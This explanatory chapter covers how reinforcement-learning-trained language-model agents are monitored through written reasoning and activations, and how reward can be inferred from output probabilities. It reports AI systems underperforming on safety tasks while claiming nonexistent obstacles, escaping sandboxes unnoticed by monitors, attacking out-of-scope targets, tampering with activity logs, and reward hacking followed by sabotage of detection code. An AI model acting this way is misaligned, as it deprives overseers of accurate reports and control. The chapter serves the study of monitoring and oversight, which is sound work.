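Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text, and later adjust it with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* treats the prompt as the initial state and the whole answer as the action. PPO and other policy-gradient methods then adjust the probability of each answer, as described earlier for the robot's turns. The reinforcement learning stage trains no separate component to predict what a user, a website or a building will do next, so the result is a model-free agent in the sense used so far.

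Unlike the robot's table of Q-values, the network already contains a lot of information when reinforcement learning begins. To reliably predict how a story about a dropped glass continues, it has to capture something about how glass behaves. It has therefore learned a good deal about the consequences of actions, and it can describe them in words.

When a language-model agent is asked what it expects to happen, its answer is also an output of the policy. The same weights produce the sentence "a left turn leads to depot A" and the decision to turn left, possibly through different computations. Training may have rewarded the sentence for sounding right to a human rater and the turn for earning a delivery fee. The owner therefore needs evidence that the agent's stated expectations are connected to its decisions.

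### Whether written reasoning drives the action

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties of this reasoning. It is *legible* if a person can follow it, has good *coverage* if it contains all the reasoning the model needed, and is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reasoned. For example, "Left leads to depot A, where the reward is 10, so I will turn left" is legible and seems complete, but it would be unfaithful if the network had already selected left before writing anything.

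The owner could check this much as Bush and colleagues checked their Sokoban probes, by changing the information and watching the behaviour. The owner would rewrite the sentence as "left leads to depot C, which pays nothing" and let the model continue from there. If it still turns left, the original sentence probably didn't determine the turn. The model might also ignore the edit because the rest of the prompt contradicts it, so the owner should change a fact that the model has no other way to check.

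There is some reason to expect the text to matter on hard problems, because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token and can extend a long calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This argument is weaker the more a model can work out without writing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked this ability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could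 solve only problems that would take those students up to about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A person can plan the delivery robot's two turns in seconds, so a model like this could easily plan them without writing anything down.

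Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to change its reasoning in some way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI found a similar trend, but it also found that models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to change their reasoning, these tests don't show how often models leave things out on their own.

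OpenAI found one case in which the written reasoning mostly didn't explain the behaviour, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes its account. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then built matched coding tasks, which the prompt presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability work. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the automated monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

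This doesn't establish that Astra had a hidden plan. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have had trouble telling these explanations apart, or even noticing the underperformance.

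### Why the reasoning is becoming less informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on how developers currently train models. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less like the human writing that models first learn from. Rewarding only the final answer could also affect the reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both.

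Later evidence supports this in part. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability in the models of the time. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models.

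Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, so the two OpenAI papers don't directly contradict each other. But the first result is a problem for anyone who hopes to inspect a model by asking it questions, because the better text prediction that should make a model's answers more knowledgeable also lets it do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

One remedy in *Monitoring Monitorability* is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run.

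Monitoring an agent's actions alone doesn't fully replace reading its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

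In 96% of runs of another pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. So if an owner tests an agent's goal by moving signs and swapping depots, a language model may recognise the test and behave differently during it.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring agents. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning was transparent in those cases. When Astra came out, The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, had written on X that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

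### Translating activations into text

Investigators can instead read the model's activations. Probes can do this, but investigators have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this by training a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

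Their method uses two copies of the model under investigation. The first writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Omitting important information would make reconstruction harder, so the descriptions should become more informative during training, and the researchers' tests confirmed that they did.

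If this worked on the delivery robot, the description at the junction might mention depot A even if the robot had written nothing about it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators that used the descriptions did better than those that relied on other tools.

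But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. It wouldn't correct a false sentence if the second copy could still use it to recover the right numbers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. As with a probe, the owner would still have to edit the activations to find out whether the network acts on the information described.

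Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed for a full account of how networks work, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

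### A new instruction and a new reward

When the owner writes "depot A has closed, deliver to B", the model's weights stay the same, but its policy gives different probabilities because the prompt has changed. This resembles giving a new task vector to one of the agents in the previous section, and both work because training covered many tasks of this kind. The instruction has no effect once it leaves the prompt, whereas training with a changed reward alters the weights and can affect every later conversation.

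Instructions can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked a target outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, often after noting in its reasoning what the assignment covered. These attacks became much less frequent when the prompt stated that anything not listed was out of scope. But instructions can also have unintended effects. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to be careful, the gap between its results on safety tasks and capability tasks grew by half.

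An instruction also has to compete with preferences from training. The way reinforcement learning changes the probabilities helps show how strong those preferences are.

### Rewards in the probabilities

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is β times the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the model's answers, where β sets how strict it is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. If training finds the best possible policy, then for every answer to a given prompt

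new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + β × log Z

Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Suppose the starting model turned left at the junction half the time, and after training with β = 0.1 it turns left 75% of the time. The odds of left against right rise from 1 to 3, so the reward for left must exceed the reward for right by 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11.

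That difference is small. In the model of human choices that Rafailov and colleagues use, raters would prefer the left turn only about 53% of the time. The trained robot still takes it three times as often as the right turn, because a small β amplifies slight preferences.

The same relation lets Rafailov and colleagues train a model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without a separate reward network. A model trained this way comes with no reward file, and the learned reward exists only in these probability ratios. The method works only with rankings, whereas policy-gradient methods can use any reward.

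To calculate a reward from the trained model's probabilities, an owner also needs the starting model and β. The owner can't tell from the result how good the situation is overall, because adding 3 to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The calculation also assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped when the robot was turning left 60% of the time, the owner would infer a difference of 0.1 × log 1.5, or about 0.04, instead of 0.11. The owner couldn't detect the mistake from these numbers, because any trained model that still gives every answer some probability is the best policy for some reward.

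The inferred reward also may not match the goal that the model pursues in other situations. If the green sign hung at depot A in every training prompt, "deliver to the sign" and "deliver to depot A" would produce the same ratios. The owner can move the sign to depot B in the prompt and compare the two models again, but this only measures how training changed behaviour in the new situation. It can't recover a reward for that situation, because the developers never assigned one.

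The formula shows how training can override an instruction. Suppose the instruction to avoid depot A would make the starting model turn left only 10% of the time, and the training reward favoured left turns equally strongly with or without that instruction.

| Reward advantage of left (β = 0.1) | Left turns without the instruction | Left turns with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
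| 0.11 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 86% |

In the last row, the model may interpret the instruction correctly and still turn left on most trips. Developers try to prevent this by rewarding the model for following instructions during training, which makes the reward depend on the prompt.

### Adjusting the reward when the model answers

The formula also gives the owner a way to make the reward count for more or less without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the starting and trained models as they generate text:

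combined probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 − m) × (trained probability)^m

The combination is the starting model when m is 0 and the trained model when m is 1. For any other positive m, it equals the policy that training would have produced with β ÷ m in place of β. For the robot that turns left 75% of the time, setting m to 0.5 gives 63% left turns and setting it to 2 gives 90%.

This is exact for complete answers, but models generate one token at a time, so the method combines the probabilities for each token, which only approximates the retrained policy. The owner also has to run two models instead of one. Liu and colleagues suggest trying several values of m on test prompts to find a good penalty strength, then training a single model with it.

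The owner can change the strength of the old reward in this way but can't introduce a new one. If the developers had trained two models from the same starting point, one for speed and one for low battery use, the owner could use the same algebra to combine them in different proportions. To add a reward for avoiding hall s1, the owner would still need a model trained on that reward.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

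According to the formula, if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, training should leave the probabilities of those answers unchanged. But the formula describes the best policy over all prompts, while real training adjusts shared weights using only the prompts it includes. Retraining the robot on one junction may therefore change what it does at others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security flaws. The training didn't involve reinforcement learning. They then asked the model questions that weren't about programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans,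 about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

A comparison model trained on the same kind of flawed code, but with users who asked for it for a computer security class, didn't become broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The assistant's apparent intentions in the examples seem to have mattered too.

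MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about tricks that make a program pass its tests without solving the task, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

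Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. The training seems to have corrected its behavior mainly in the situations it covered, just as the retrained maze agents described earlier kept old goals that their new training never tested. An owner who retrains a language model to drive the robot should therefore test it on tasks unrelated to deliveries, both in conversation and in the settings where it will act.

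MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that an instruction could reduce misalignment without changing the reward. When they told the model during training that using the tricks was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tasks was 75–90% lower.
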